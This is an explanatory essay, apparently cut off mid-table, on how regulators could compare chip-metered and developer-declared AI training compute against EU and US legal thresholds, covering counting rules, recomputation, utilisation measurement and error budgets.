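# How large a gap between metered and declared training compute should trigger scrutiny

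## Declared compute, metered compute and the legal thresholds

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic that computer chips carry out to produce an AI model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication of numbers stored in the format that chips use for fractions. The similar abbreviation FLOP/s means operations per second and measures a chip's speed. Training Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

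Some laws impose duties when a model's training compute exceeds a set amount, the compute threshold (T). Developers calculate their own total and report it as the declared compute (D). Logs from the training chips could supply a second figure, the metered compute (M). Even an honest developer's two figures would differ, because they come from different inputs and do not always cover the same work. A regulator with both figures would have to decide how large a gap to accept.

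### Why the law counts operations

Developers cannot be sure how capable a model will be until they have built it, but they know beforehand roughly how much compute they will pay for. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, bases much of its case for compute thresholds on this fact. Scaling laws link compute to capability. They describe the observed pattern that a language model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly as compute, model size and data grow. Compute also requires chips, electricity and money, so an outsider can check it at least roughly without seeing the model's design. A threshold mainly affects well-funded firms, since the study equates 10^25 FLOP with a training cost of about $7 million.

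Training compute has become a less reliable guide to what a model can do. Tülu 405B, a model from the research institute AllenAI, went through a late stage of training that taught it which answers people prefer. Erben and colleagues estimate that this stage used about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, some five orders of magnitude less than the original training run. The overall gain in test scores was small, but they warn that stages like this, which use little compute, can sharply improve particular abilities. A model can also gain from extra computation while it answers users, and Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that the existing thresholds don't count that computation at all.

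A threshold is a coarse filter for choosing which models deserve a closer look. A model trained with 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP is not noticeably safer than one trained with 1.01 × 10^25, but the law treats the two very differently, and a modest error in the total can put a developer on the wrong side of the threshold.

### Two ways to work out the total

The hardware-based method multiplies four quantities:

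C = N × L × H × U

Training compute can be estimated by multiplying the number of chips (N), the time in seconds for which they ran (L), the peak speed of each chip in FLOP/s (H) and the utilisation (U), which is the share of that peak speed the chips achieved. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of an image-generating model that took 200,000 chip-hours, or 7.2 × 10^8 chip-seconds, on Nvidia A100s. At a peak of 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip and an assumed utilisation of 50 percent, the total is about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP.

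Utilisation is below 100 percent because no chip runs at its peak for long. Parts of it have to wait for data from memory or for an earlier calculation to finish. Erben and colleagues give 20 to 60 percent as the usual range of model utilisation for training language models. Model utilisation counts only the operations that the model's mathematics requires. Hardware utilisation counts everything the chip does, including calculations that it repeats to save memory, so for the same run it is at least as high and often higher.

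The estimate depends heavily on U, the utilisation rate. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips for Llama 3.1 405B, each with a peak speed close to 10^15 FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format that is standard for training. A cluster of that size would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 12 days at 60 percent utilisation and in about 35 days at 20 percent. An observer who knew the exact number of chips and the dates of the run, but had to guess U from the usual range, could be wrong by a factor of three. The observer would also need to know which number format the run used, because H, the chip's peak speed, typically about doubles each time the length of the numbers is halved.

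The architecture-based method needs no data about hardware:

C ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The short formula for training compute multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) by the number of tokens (the fragments of words it trains on), and then by six. Passing one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The return pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about four more. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A more detailed count that includes the extra work of processing long passages gives 4.06 × 10^25, and Erben and colleagues take the difference of about 6 percent as a sign that the short formula is good enough for most purposes. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters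 for each token, so only those active parameters go into the formula.

The developer can apply the architecture formula before training starts, using only the plan. An outsider usually cannot, because companies guard the size of their models and training data. Chip counts and running times are less sensitive, which is one reason Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation. The European Commission accepts either method, or any other, provided the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30 percent. A declared figure may therefore come from either formula, whereas a metered figure by definition comes from hardware data.

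### Where the thresholds lie and what crossing them triggers

Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, as large language models do. If training such a model takes more than 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that it has "high-impact capabilities" and classes it as posing systemic risk. Article 52 then requires the provider, the firm that puts the model on the market, to notify the Commission without delay and within two weeks at most. The two weeks begin when the provider learns that the model will cross the threshold, which can be before training starts. The Commission therefore expects providers to estimate the total before the main training run and, if the estimate is below the threshold, to keep monitoring their actual use of compute. The notification gives the total to two significant figures, along with the method used to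 calculate it. Rounding alone can change the declared figure by nearly 5 percent, as when 1.049 becomes 1.0.

Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its infrastructure against cyberattack. A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its compute total, but the duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact warrant it, and the same duties then apply.

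Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand information, evaluate models itself and require a provider to recall one. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Act also requires providers of general-purpose models below the threshold to document their training compute and give the documents to the Commission's AI Office on request, so the office can obtain a declared figure even if the provider never sent a notification.

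The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Erben and colleagues recommend raising it to 10^26, arguing that 10^25 catches too many older models. The compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that pace, a fixed threshold soon covers models well behind the leaders.

The United States has no federal threshold in force. Executive Order 14110 required developers to report models above 10^26 FLOP from October 2023 until a second order revoked it in January 2025. States have since adopted the same threshold. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Their developers must publish a transparency report on release and notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue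 above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, and the state's Attorney General can seek penalties from these larger firms of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26 but does not take effect until 1 January 2027, as the legal publisher Mondaq reported in April 2026 in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*.

Under all of these laws, developers calculate their own training compute. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the European, American and British approaches in April and found that each relied on self-reported figures, with no independent technical means of confirming them. The AI Office can ask for the inputs to a calculation, and Erben and colleagues suggest that it should require both a hardware-based and an architecture-based estimate and check whether they disagree. This would expose careless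 errors but, as they concede, would do much less to detect fraud, because both estimates come from the same provider, which can falsify one and adjust the other to fit.

Cloud companies hold better evidence. Their billing systems already record which chips a customer used and for how long, and Ansari rates such records as usable for monitoring today. But the records do not cover developers who own their chips, or show the total for a customer who spreads work over several clouds. About three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would need help from other governments or voluntary cooperation from the companies.

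### What a meter on the chip would record

A meter built into the chip would make the evidence harder to falsify. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a chip that keeps a running count of some measure of its activity, such as clock cycles, in a protected area that the operator's software cannot alter. The chip signs the count with a secret cryptographic key that no other chip has. A regulator with the matching public key can then confirm that the count came from that chip and that nobody changed it in transit.

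A signature of this kind proves where a count of clock cycles came from, but the count still has to be converted to FLOP. A chip can spend a cycle on thousands of useful multiplications or on waiting for memory, so calculating M from the count requires something like the hardware formula, with an assumption about utilisation. A meter that counted operations directly would remove that step, though it would also count work that the declared figure leaves out.

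The regulator also needs to know which chips took part. An operator could submit genuine, correctly signed logs from only some of the machines, or split a run among several data centres. Each log would pass inspection, but the total would be too low. O'Gara and colleagues therefore pair metering with a way to verify how many chips a cluster contains and how they are connected.

The H100 already has internal counters for floating-point operations, instructions, memory traffic and power, and Ansari describes adapting them as the cheapest way to meter compute. But Nvidia designed them for debugging, and firmware interfaces can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest option against an operator who wants to cheat. They might work for domestic rules where developers cooperate.

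Sturdier designs remain proposals. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor" that would monitor the data and instructions going in and out. Processors on many chips could pool their records and certify that training a model took less than a given number of FLOP without revealing the exact total. Tampering with the enclosure would wipe the signing keys. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues acknowledge that several technical problems still need solving and that early versions may have to compromise on security. Another design that Ansari reviews would spread about 10,000 tiny security blocks across a chip, taking up less than 1 percent of its area. Each block would track an allowance that shrinks as the chip computes.

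Ansari places on-chip metering as a whole in the category "requires R&D", meaning it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. One estimate in the same survey is that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to reach data centres. Erben and colleagues write that the technology for a comprehensive system "is not available yet".

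A regulator that asked for a metered figure now would receive one reconstructed from ordinary records: chip-hours from billing or scheduling systems, peak speeds from datasheets, and utilisation from counters that the operator controls. The records would probably be averages over the cluster. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, some hardware fails about every half hour, and Erben and colleagues advise regulators to accept aggregated figures because the individual logs would be unwieldy.

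### The gap

Suppose that a developer declares 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP and that the chip logs, counting the same operations, come to 1.1 × 10^25. The ratio of metered to declared compute, M/D, is 1.22, and the two figures fall on opposite sides of the 10^25 FLOP threshold in European law. An over-generous assumption about utilisation could produce a gap of that size, but so could a developer trimming the total to stay below the threshold, and the two figures alone are not enough to tell which happened. If the logs had come to 5 × 10^25, few people would attribute the difference to measurement error.

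## Why an honest declaration and an honest meter disagree

A gap between metered and declared compute has three possible causes. The two figures may cover different work, because chips log every operation and the law requires developers to declare only some of them. They may cover the same work but differ because of measurement error. Or the developer may have declared too little on purpose.

Differences in coverage are the easiest to deal with, because each has a known direction and, if the developer kept records, a known size. A developer who can show that an abandoned training run used 10^24 FLOP can subtract that amount from the total in the chip logs, and nobody has to decide how much error is acceptable.

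### What developers have to count

Under Recital 111 of the AI Act, training compute includes computation from activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training (the main training run), synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. In its guidelines, the European Commission concludes from this that, as a general rule, providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, though it lists several exceptions. The guidelines do not bind providers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

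Large AI companies had already published their own rules through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in *Measuring Training Compute* (2024). In a study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues propose that developers count a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on that model's current state.

| Kind of work | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum | Erben and colleagues |
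|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | Count, including rejected samples, unless the data are public | No rule | Leave out if other models could reuse the data; count if the data depend on the model in training |
| Combined models | Count the training of all the weights | Count all of it if the developer trains the combination further as one model | Merged weights: count a shared base once and add the rest. Mixture-of-experts built from existing models: count only the largest |
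| Discarded experiments | Leave out if they contributed only lessons for people | Leave out | Leave out |
| Evaluations | Leave out if purely diagnostic | No rule | Leave out |
| Distillation teachers | Leave out the teacher's training | No rule | Leave out the training of a finished teacher, count the running of it |
| Recomputation | Leave out | Leave out | No explicit rule |

The sharpest conflict is over synthetic data, which is training material that a model generated. In the Commission's example, a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100. Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute for a dataset that the developer could reuse to train other models, because it resembles any other dataset, though they concede that recital 111 suggests counting it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the training compute of published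 models, puts synthetic data generation for Microsoft's phi-4 at about 25 percent of the model's pre-training compute, and calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case. Epoch leaves synthetic data out of its own estimates, as the revoked American executive order did, so a provider that used the same method for a European declaration would declare too little compute.

Erben and colleagues agree with the Commission that the compute used to generate training data counts when the data depend on the model being trained. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, spent about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP choosing each move and about 10^11 learning from it. A developer who applied the architecture formula to the learning step alone would declare roughly one five-hundredth of the true total.

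Combined models produce a gap of up to tenfold. Suppose a developer builds a mixture-of-experts model from ten existing models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's rule gives a total of at least 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest of the ten, or 10^25 FLOP, and they acknowledge that a developer could exploit this by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones that go uncounted. The Forum's answer depends on whether the developer trains the combined model further.

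The rules agree on discarded work, but the line between what counts and what doesn't is a fine one. In its example, the Commission counts the compute used to generate 90 rejected samples, because the developer had to generate them to find the ten good ones. It does not count a synthetic data experiment that failed outright, though the chip logs would look the same in both cases.

Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher", uses compute to train the teacher, to run it to produce the outputs, and to train the small model. The Commission exempts the teacher's training. Its list of exemptions does not mention running the teacher, so that compute presumably counts under the general rule. Erben and colleagues also count it.

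Under the guidelines, one training run can have several correct totals, for two reasons. First, the Commission says that providers "need not" include the exempt items, so a cautious provider could include them and honestly declare more than another provider with an identical run. Second, the guidelines define training compute in two ways. For a model without systemic risk, it is only the compute that directly updates parameters. For deciding whether a model crosses 10^25 FLOP, it is the wider cumulative total. A model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP of direct training and 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to generate private synthetic data would be under the threshold on the narrow definition but over it on the cumulative one, which is the one that applies. Before comparing declared and metered compute, a regulator has to find out which items the provider counted.

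Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, reject most of these exclusions. They want developers to count everything they spend on a model, including recomputation, discarded branches and training teacher models, because developers with an incentive to report low totals will move work into whatever category is exempt. They would exempt only openly available resources that a developer obtains free from others, and activities that solely reduce risks to society. Erben and colleagues advise against the risk exemption, since safety training often improves capabilities too.

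### Operations that the model does not need

Recomputation is the exclusion that matters most for a chip meter, because it happens during the main training run. The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, which can take up more memory than the chips have. Developers therefore often discard many of these results and recompute them when the backward pass needs them. The Forum excludes the repeated operations because they save memory without making the model more capable.

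*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a data centre operator that claims a training run of 10^25 FLOP although its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25, because they did a lot of recomputing. The ratio of metered to declared compute (M/D) is 1.5, even though both figures are correct. The operator's figure is based on model utilisation, which excludes the repeated operations, while the chips' records are based on hardware utilisation, which includes them. If hardware utilisation was 60 percent, model utilisation was 40 percent.

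The example is hypothetical, and its ratio of 1.5 is on the high side. The forward pass accounts for two of the six operations in the architecture formula, so repeating all of it once adds a third, which gives a ratio of 1.33. A ratio of 1.5 would take one and a half extra forward passes. Developers can nest recomputation so that some steps run more than twice, but a regulator given a ratio of 1.5 would have good reason to ask how the developer reached it.

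A chip cannot measure model utilisation by itself. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) gives the usual definition:

model utilisation = (tokens per second × operations required per token) ÷ peak speed

The number of tokens and the operations per token come from the training software and the model's design, whereas a chip's counters record its own activity. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a way to calculate a chip's share of peak speed without changing the training software, by combining its clock speed with a counter of how busy its matrix-multiplication circuits are. Such a counter includes repeated multiplications as well as new ones, so recomputation raises the reading.

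A regulator must therefore check which kind of utilisation went into a metered figure before correcting it. If M came from activity counters, it includes recomputation and needs the adjustment. If M is chip-hours multiplied by peak speed and the developer's reported model utilisation, it already excludes recomputation, and subtracting recomputation again would make M too low, by as much as a third in Scher and Thiergart's example.

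### Number formats, shared chips and several sites

The Commission, the Forum and Erben and colleagues all count each operation once, however many bits its numbers have. This simplifies the declaration but makes compute harder to calculate from a meter, because an activity reading is a share of peak speed, and peak speed depends on the number format. Suppose a chip spends half its active time on 16-bit numbers and half on 8-bit numbers, which it handles twice as fast. A regulator who assumed 16-bit numbers throughout would count two operations for every three performed. The developer can prevent this error by recording which format each phase of training used.

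Records cannot settle how to count compute done in very short number formats. For models that replace most multiplications with 1-bit operations, Erben and colleagues suggest lowering the formula's factor from 6 to as little as 0.16. They derive that figure from energy use, which is hard to reconcile with the rule that every operation counts equally. If a developer used it while the meter counted operations, the metered figure would be almost 40 times the declared one.

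Jobs that share a chip are harder to separate. Current tools report utilisation only for the whole chip, so a chip that trains one model while answering users' questions with another produces a single reading. Erben and colleagues think this is rare in the largest training runs. Where it happens, they advise assuming the shortest number format in use, which deliberately errs towards overestimating compute. Alternatively, the training run can have its own chips, though this may slow communication between machines.

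Training in several locations usually makes M too low. A log from the developer's own cluster leaves out fine-tuning on rented chips and the compute used to generate synthetic data bought from another company's model. Phi-4, for example, learned partly from text generated by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The developer may not know how much compute that took, and Casper and colleagues would accept an estimate based on the price of the data.

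The logs must also cover any training after release. The Commission treats a model's later development by the same provider as part of the same model, so a meter reading that ends on release day can fall short of the model's total compute.

Billing records can help find missing pieces. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes audits in which cloud companies would report each customer's total FLOP twice a year to the US Bureau of Industry and Security or to accredited auditors. But this total would include everything the customer did, including experiments and running finished models, so it is an upper limit on the compute the customer used for training with that cloud company.

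Petrie and colleagues propose a way to avoid some of this bookkeeping. The secure processor beside each chip would attach a "receipt" to every intermediate result, recording how much computation went into it. A regulator could follow the receipts back to the model's random starting point and add up the operations that led to the final weights, wherever they took place. Abandoned branches would not be counted. The processors would have to avoid counting the same work repeatedly, since one chip's result may feed thousands of others. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests keeping a list of every source chip and its count, which would take about 30 megabytes for a million sources.

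Receipts would not match the Commission's definition without further work, because they would include recomputation. They would probably also lead back from a distilled model to its teacher, and so add the teacher's training, which the Commission exempts.

### A reconciliation, line by line

In this example, which uses invented figures, a developer declares 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP under the Commission's rules. Activity counters on the chips in its own cluster log a raw total of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP over the whole period of the model's development.

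| Line (illustrative) | Change (10^25 FLOP) | Running total (10^25 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw log from the developer's cluster | | 1.60 |
| Answering users with an older model | −0.10 | 1.50 |
| Abandoned training branch | −0.10 | 1.40 |
| Evaluations of the new model | −0.05 | 1.35 |
| Recomputation during training | −0.25 | 1.10 |
| Fine-tuning on rented cloud chips | +0.04 | 1.14 |
| Synthetic data bought from another company | +0.02 | 1.16 |

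The raw M/D is 1.45. After adjustment it is 1.05.

The recomputation line needs the most care. After the first three deductions, 1.35 × 10^25 operations remain. Of these, 0.10 × 10^25 went into generating private synthetic data, which counts under the Commission's rules but involves no backward pass and so no recomputation. The other 1.25 × 10^25 went into training, where the chips performed 1.25 operations for every one that training would have required without recomputation. Dividing by that ratio leaves 1.00 × 10^25, so the deduction is 0.25 × 10^25. If the developer had divided the entire raw log by 1.25 before making the other corrections, the final figure would have been 1.09 × 10^25 instead of 1.16 × 10^25, a 6 percent difference caused only by the order of the steps.

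The choice of counting rules matters even more. If the synthetic data were reusable, Erben and colleagues would leave out both the private and the purchased data, which would lower the total to 1.04 × 10^25. Casper and colleagues would add back the recomputation, the abandoned branch and most or all of the evaluations, which would raise it to as much as 1.56 × 10^25. Honest totals from the same logs can therefore differ by a factor of up to 1.5.

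### Why the tolerance should apply after adjustment

A tolerance applied after adjustment has to cover only measurement error. If a regulator instead compared the raw log with the declaration, it would have to allow a ratio of at least 1.45 to accept the honest developer in the example. A second developer that did no recomputing and ran nothing else on its chips could then leave out almost a third of its training compute without triggering scrutiny.

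The raw comparison can also hide a gap. Suppose a developer's chips log 1.1 × 10^25 and it declares the same amount, but it also bought synthetic data that took 0.3 × 10^25 to generate. M/D is 1 before adjustment and 1.27 after.

The developer supplies the adjustments, and a dishonest one could inflate them. In the reconciliation above, deductions removed 0.5 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the raw log. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a worse case, in which a firm with its own data centre claims that 80 percent of its compute serves users and 20 percent trains models, when the whole facility is working on one large training run. If the regulator accepted that claim, the adjusted M would be a fifth of the true figure and would match the false declaration.

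This is a serious objection, but leaving M unadjusted would not answer it. The declared figure already leaves out recomputation, abandoned branches and evaluations, and the regulator has only the developer's word for them. Adjusting M lists each omission on its own line, so the regulator can ask for evidence about it. The Commission already expects providers to document their assumptions and uncertainties, and Casper and colleagues want an itemised, auditable report that justifies every exemption.

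Outsiders can check some lines more easily than others, and recomputation is among the easier ones. The regulator can calculate how much the stated method should add and limit the deduction accordingly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes setting such a cap by multiplying the declared model operations by a deliberately low estimate of the ratio of hardware to model utilisation, and treating anything above that as unexplained. With a cap of 1.2 in the illustrative case, the regulator would accept 1.20 × 10^25 of the 1.25 × 10^25 operations spent on training. The other 0.05 × 10^25 would go back into M, raising M/D from 1.05 to 1.10.

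Scher and Thiergart describe a stronger check, in which a verifier repeats small segments of the training run from saved copies of the model, in a data centre both sides trust. If the verifier also logged the chips during the repeat, it could measure the recomputation ratio directly. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the method needs one to five years of development. Developers could start keeping the necessary records, including saved copies, data and settings, within a year.

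Work for users is harder to confirm when the developer owns the chips, because no cloud company can see whether thousands of machines were exchanging data as they would in a large training run. Abandoned branches and evaluations leave few traces outside the developer's own files. Compute bought elsewhere has to be added to the metered total, but a developer trying to stay under a threshold has no reason to mention it, and the regulator would need invoices or the cloud companies' records to find it.

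The objection is an argument for fewer exclusions. Erben and colleagues advise against definitions that exempt particular techniques because chip logs cannot show which technique an operation served, although their own proposal contains several exemptions. Counting everything, as Casper and colleagues want, would remove most of the deductions. But a developer could then cross a legal threshold by recomputing to save memory, with no gain in capability, and the 10^25 threshold would cover smaller models than it does under the Commission's current rules.

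As long as the exclusions remain, the regulator can require evidence for each deduction and reject any that lack it. If the developer in the illustrative case had no records of the abandoned branch or the evaluations, M would be 1.31 × 10^25 and M/D would be 1.19. If it had no evidence for the recomputation deduction either, M/D would be 1.42, close to the raw ratio of 1.45. A developer with good records would have a ratio of 1.05, and the tolerance would have to cover only the remaining 5 percent.

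## How uncertain each figure is, and how the uncertainties combine

Whether measurement error could explain a 5 percent gap between metered and declared compute depends on how accurate the two figures are. A regulator can estimate their accuracy with an error budget, which lists each source of error and its estimated size. Together, these errors give the combined uncertainty (sigma), the spread that measurement error alone would produce in an honest developer's M/D.

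### Errors in the declared figure

A developer using the architecture formula knows the inputs almost exactly, because the number of parameters is a design decision and the training software logs how many tokens the model has processed. Some error comes from the formula itself. The short version leaves out attention, the part of the model that compares each token with others in the same passage, so its estimate for Llama 3.1 405B was about 6 percent below the detailed count. Attention takes more compute as passages get longer, so the gap varies between models. Only about 5 percent of Llama's training used passages of 131,000 tokens. Erben and colleagues advise switching to a detailed formula if most of a model's training uses passages of about that length.

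Compute for the later stages of training is harder to estimate, but errors in it often have less effect on the total. Erben and colleagues estimate that teaching Llama 3.1 405B from example answers took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 1 percent of the total, although they had to guess how many examples each step used. Even if that estimate were off by a factor of two, the total would change by only about 1 percent. The same error would matter more for DeepSeek-R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to reason step by step, because about 20 percent of its compute came after pre-training. A developer that counted only half of that 20 percent would declare about 10 percent too little.

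Bugs cause the largest errors. Training software often calculates model utilisation from a built-in formula for the operations each token requires, and the formula can be wrong for a new design. In *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, engineers at Nvidia compared the software's figures with chip counters across 608 training jobs and found two such bugs, which affected 82 of the jobs. In one, a mixture-of-experts model compressed its data before passing them to the experts, but the software counted the experts' operations as if the data were full size. It reported 54 percent of peak speed when the counters showed 26 percent, a ratio of metered to reported compute of 0.47. Correcting the formula lowered the software's figure to 18 percent, leaving a ratio of 1.39 that the paper does not explain. The other bug made the software report 25 percent when the counters showed 16 percent.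 After the engineers fixed it, the software and the counters agreed to within 3 to 4 percent on later runs of a similar model.

Both bugs overstated the compute, but a formula that missed part of a new design would understate it. A regulator shouldn't widen the tolerance to cover such mistakes, because a margin wide enough to allow a twofold error would also allow a false declaration of the same size. Instead, the developer can correct the formula and declare again.

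### Errors in the metered figure

Monitoring tools use the word "utilisation" for several different things. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025), a study of the Perlmutter supercomputer, describes a common counter that records the fraction of time a chip was running any program at all. A chip can score 100 percent on this counter while working at a third of its peak speed. In that case, a regulator who put the reading into the hardware formula would get three times the true compute. Hardware counters can also be noisy, so the study used only those that the centre's staff had validated.

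The counters in Nvidia's method are much closer to what a regulator needs, because they track the circuits that do the matrix multiplications. For each combination of chip and number format, the engineers ran 500 randomly sized multiplications, each requiring a known amount of work. The raw readings were usually 1 to 2 percentage points too high. Chips multiply matrices in fixed-size tiles, and when a matrix does not fill the last tile, the chip pads it with zeros and multiplies those too. For large matrices with convenient dimensions, padding added 2 to 3 percent to the work on average and 9 percent at most. For large matrices of arbitrary size, it added about 5 percent on average and 12 percent at most.

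After the engineers corrected for padding, almost all the readings were within 2 percentage points of the true value. But the correction requires the dimensions of the matrices, which reveal part of the model's design. A regulator without them would have to use an average. Nvidia, which makes the chips, also ran the tests, and the benchmark was pure matrix multiplication, which is simpler than a training run.

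An error in measured utilisation, stated in percentage points, understates the resulting percentage error in metered compute. A 2-point error puts metered compute off by 5 percent when utilisation is 40 percent, and by 14 percent when utilisation is 14 percent.

The 608 production jobs are a more realistic test, though this test compares the counters with the software's figures, which have errors of their own. The average gap was 6.2 percentage points, on an average utilisation of only 25 percent. Much of that gap came from small jobs and the two bugs. Jobs with at least 768 chips had average gaps between 0.3 and 4.1 points, depending on their size, or about 2 to 12 percent of the compute the software reported. Recomputation would also account for some of the gap.

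Records can also be missing or too coarse. Suppose 3 percent of a cluster's chip-hours have no utilisation data, and the regulator fills them in with the average of 40 percent. M is then 3 percent too high if those chips were idle, and 1.5 percent too low if they were running at 60 percent. Gaps of this size have little effect on M, but gaps can be far larger. In the Nvidia clusters, about 80 percent of chip-hours had no utilisation figure from the training software, which is one reason the engineers turned to counters.

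Erben and colleagues would accept averages in place of individual logs, which introduces a subtler error. Suppose a run spends half its time on 16,000 chips at 45 percent utilisation and half on 8,000 chips at 30 percent. The simple averages are 12,000 chips and 37.5 percent. Their product is 6 percent below the true total because utilisation was higher when more chips were running. The developer can avoid this error by weighting average utilisation by chip-hours.

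Failed chips have little effect on model utilisation. A chip failed about every three hours during the training of Llama 3, but Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that this lowered utilisation by 1 percent.

### When utilisation is a guess

Without counters, the regulator must assume a utilisation rate, and that assumption is the largest source of error. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains how the organisation fills in its database of models, gives 30 to 50 percent as typical for large training runs, a narrower range than the 20 to 60 percent that Erben and colleagues use. Epoch prefers to count operations where it can, because hardware estimates usually depend on an assumed utilisation rate.

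Real jobs can fall outside both ranges. In the Nvidia data, jobs with 5,888 chips averaged 13.6 percent and those with 1,536 chips averaged 12.4 percent. These jobs came from an internal research group and may not resemble a company's main training run. Still, a regulator who assumed 35 percent for a job running at 13.6 percent would overestimate its compute by a factor of 2.6.

There is little public evidence on this question. When Epoch AI analysed why training compute has grown, only 22 of the models it studied had a utilisation estimate. Utilisation in those models rose by about 10 percent a year, though the data were also consistent with no rise. If the trend is real, a regulator using a three-year-old utilisation figure would underestimate M by about a quarter.

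### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Random errors differ from one reading to the next, so they largely cancel over many readings. If 10,000 chips each had an independent error of 5 percent, the error in their total would be about 0.05 percent. The Nvidia engineers saw this with clock speed, which monitoring tools record only as a snapshot. The clock on an H100 jumped between about 1,200 and 1,560 megahertz during a single sustained task. Yet in a test on a newer chip, snapshots taken every 30 seconds for 50 minutes gave an average utilisation accurate to about 0.2 percentage points.

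The engineers saw the same effect in a training run that used 6,144 chips for about 30 days. Moment by moment, the counters' figures and the software's had a correlation of 0.72, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When the engineers averaged both figures over each of the run's 174 jobs, the correlation rose to 0.98.

Systematic errors push every reading in the same direction, so taking more readings doesn't reduce them. Padding, for example, raises the figure on every chip. Using the wrong maximum clock speed also causes a systematic error. The H100's matrix circuits reach at most 1,830 megahertz, but the chip's advertised maximum is 1,980. An analyst who divided every clock reading by 1,980 instead of 1,830 would get a metered total about 8 percent too low.

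A run near 10^25 FLOP produces so many readings that random errors almost average out, and sigma is almost entirely systematic error. The *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, which national measurement institutes use as their standard reference, recommends correcting for any systematic effect whose size is known. The uncertainty of the correction then goes into the budget. If padding adds between 2 and 8 percent, the regulator should deduct 5 percent and enter the remaining uncertainty of about 3 percent either way.

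### Why the errors combine in logarithms

Percentages are awkward for comparing metered compute (M) with declared compute (D). If the metered figure is twice the declared one, M/D is 2, or 100 percent over. If it is half the declared one, M/D is 0.5, or 50 percent under. Both errors are a factor of two, but the percentages differ, and the two ratios average 1.25, which wrongly suggests that metered figures tend to run high.

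Logarithms remove the lopsidedness, since the natural logarithm (ln) of 2 is 0.69 and that of 0.5 is −0.69, which average to zero. Small logarithms are also easy to read, since 0.05 means a difference of about 5 percent.

They also turn multiplication into addition, which suits the hardware formula:

ln M = ln N + ln L + ln H + ln U

Each input's error now adds to the total separately. The Guide's rule for errors that are independent of one another is to square their standard deviations, add the squares and take the square root:

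sigma = √(s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

The result is smaller than the plain sum, because independent errors are rarely all in the same direction. The Guide applies the same rule directly to percentage errors in a product, which works well when the errors are small. Logarithms are safer for an input as uncertain as utilisation.

Many of the entries are ranges, but the rule uses standard deviations. If every value in a range is equally likely, the standard deviation is the width of the range divided by √12. For example, a declared figure of 1.1 × 10^25 could have been rounded from anything between 1.05 × 10^25 and 1.15 × 10^25. The natural logarithms of those limits differ by 0.09, so rounding contributes a standard deviation of 0.026.

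### A budget worked through

The table below gives an illustrative uncertainty budget for the developer in the earlier reconciliation. The counter entry assumes an error of up to 2 percentage points at 40 percent utilisation, and the recomputation entry assumes the regulator knows the recomputation ratio to within about 5 percent.

| Source of error (illustrative) | Standard deviation of the logarithm |
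|---|---|
| Declared: formula for operations per token | 0.02 |
| Declared: fine-tuning and synthetic data | 0.03 |
| Declared: rounding to two significant figures | 0.03 |
| Metered: activity counters | 0.03 |
| Metered: mix of number formats | 0.03 |
| Metered: missing or averaged logs | 0.02 |
| Metered: recomputation adjustment | 0.05 |
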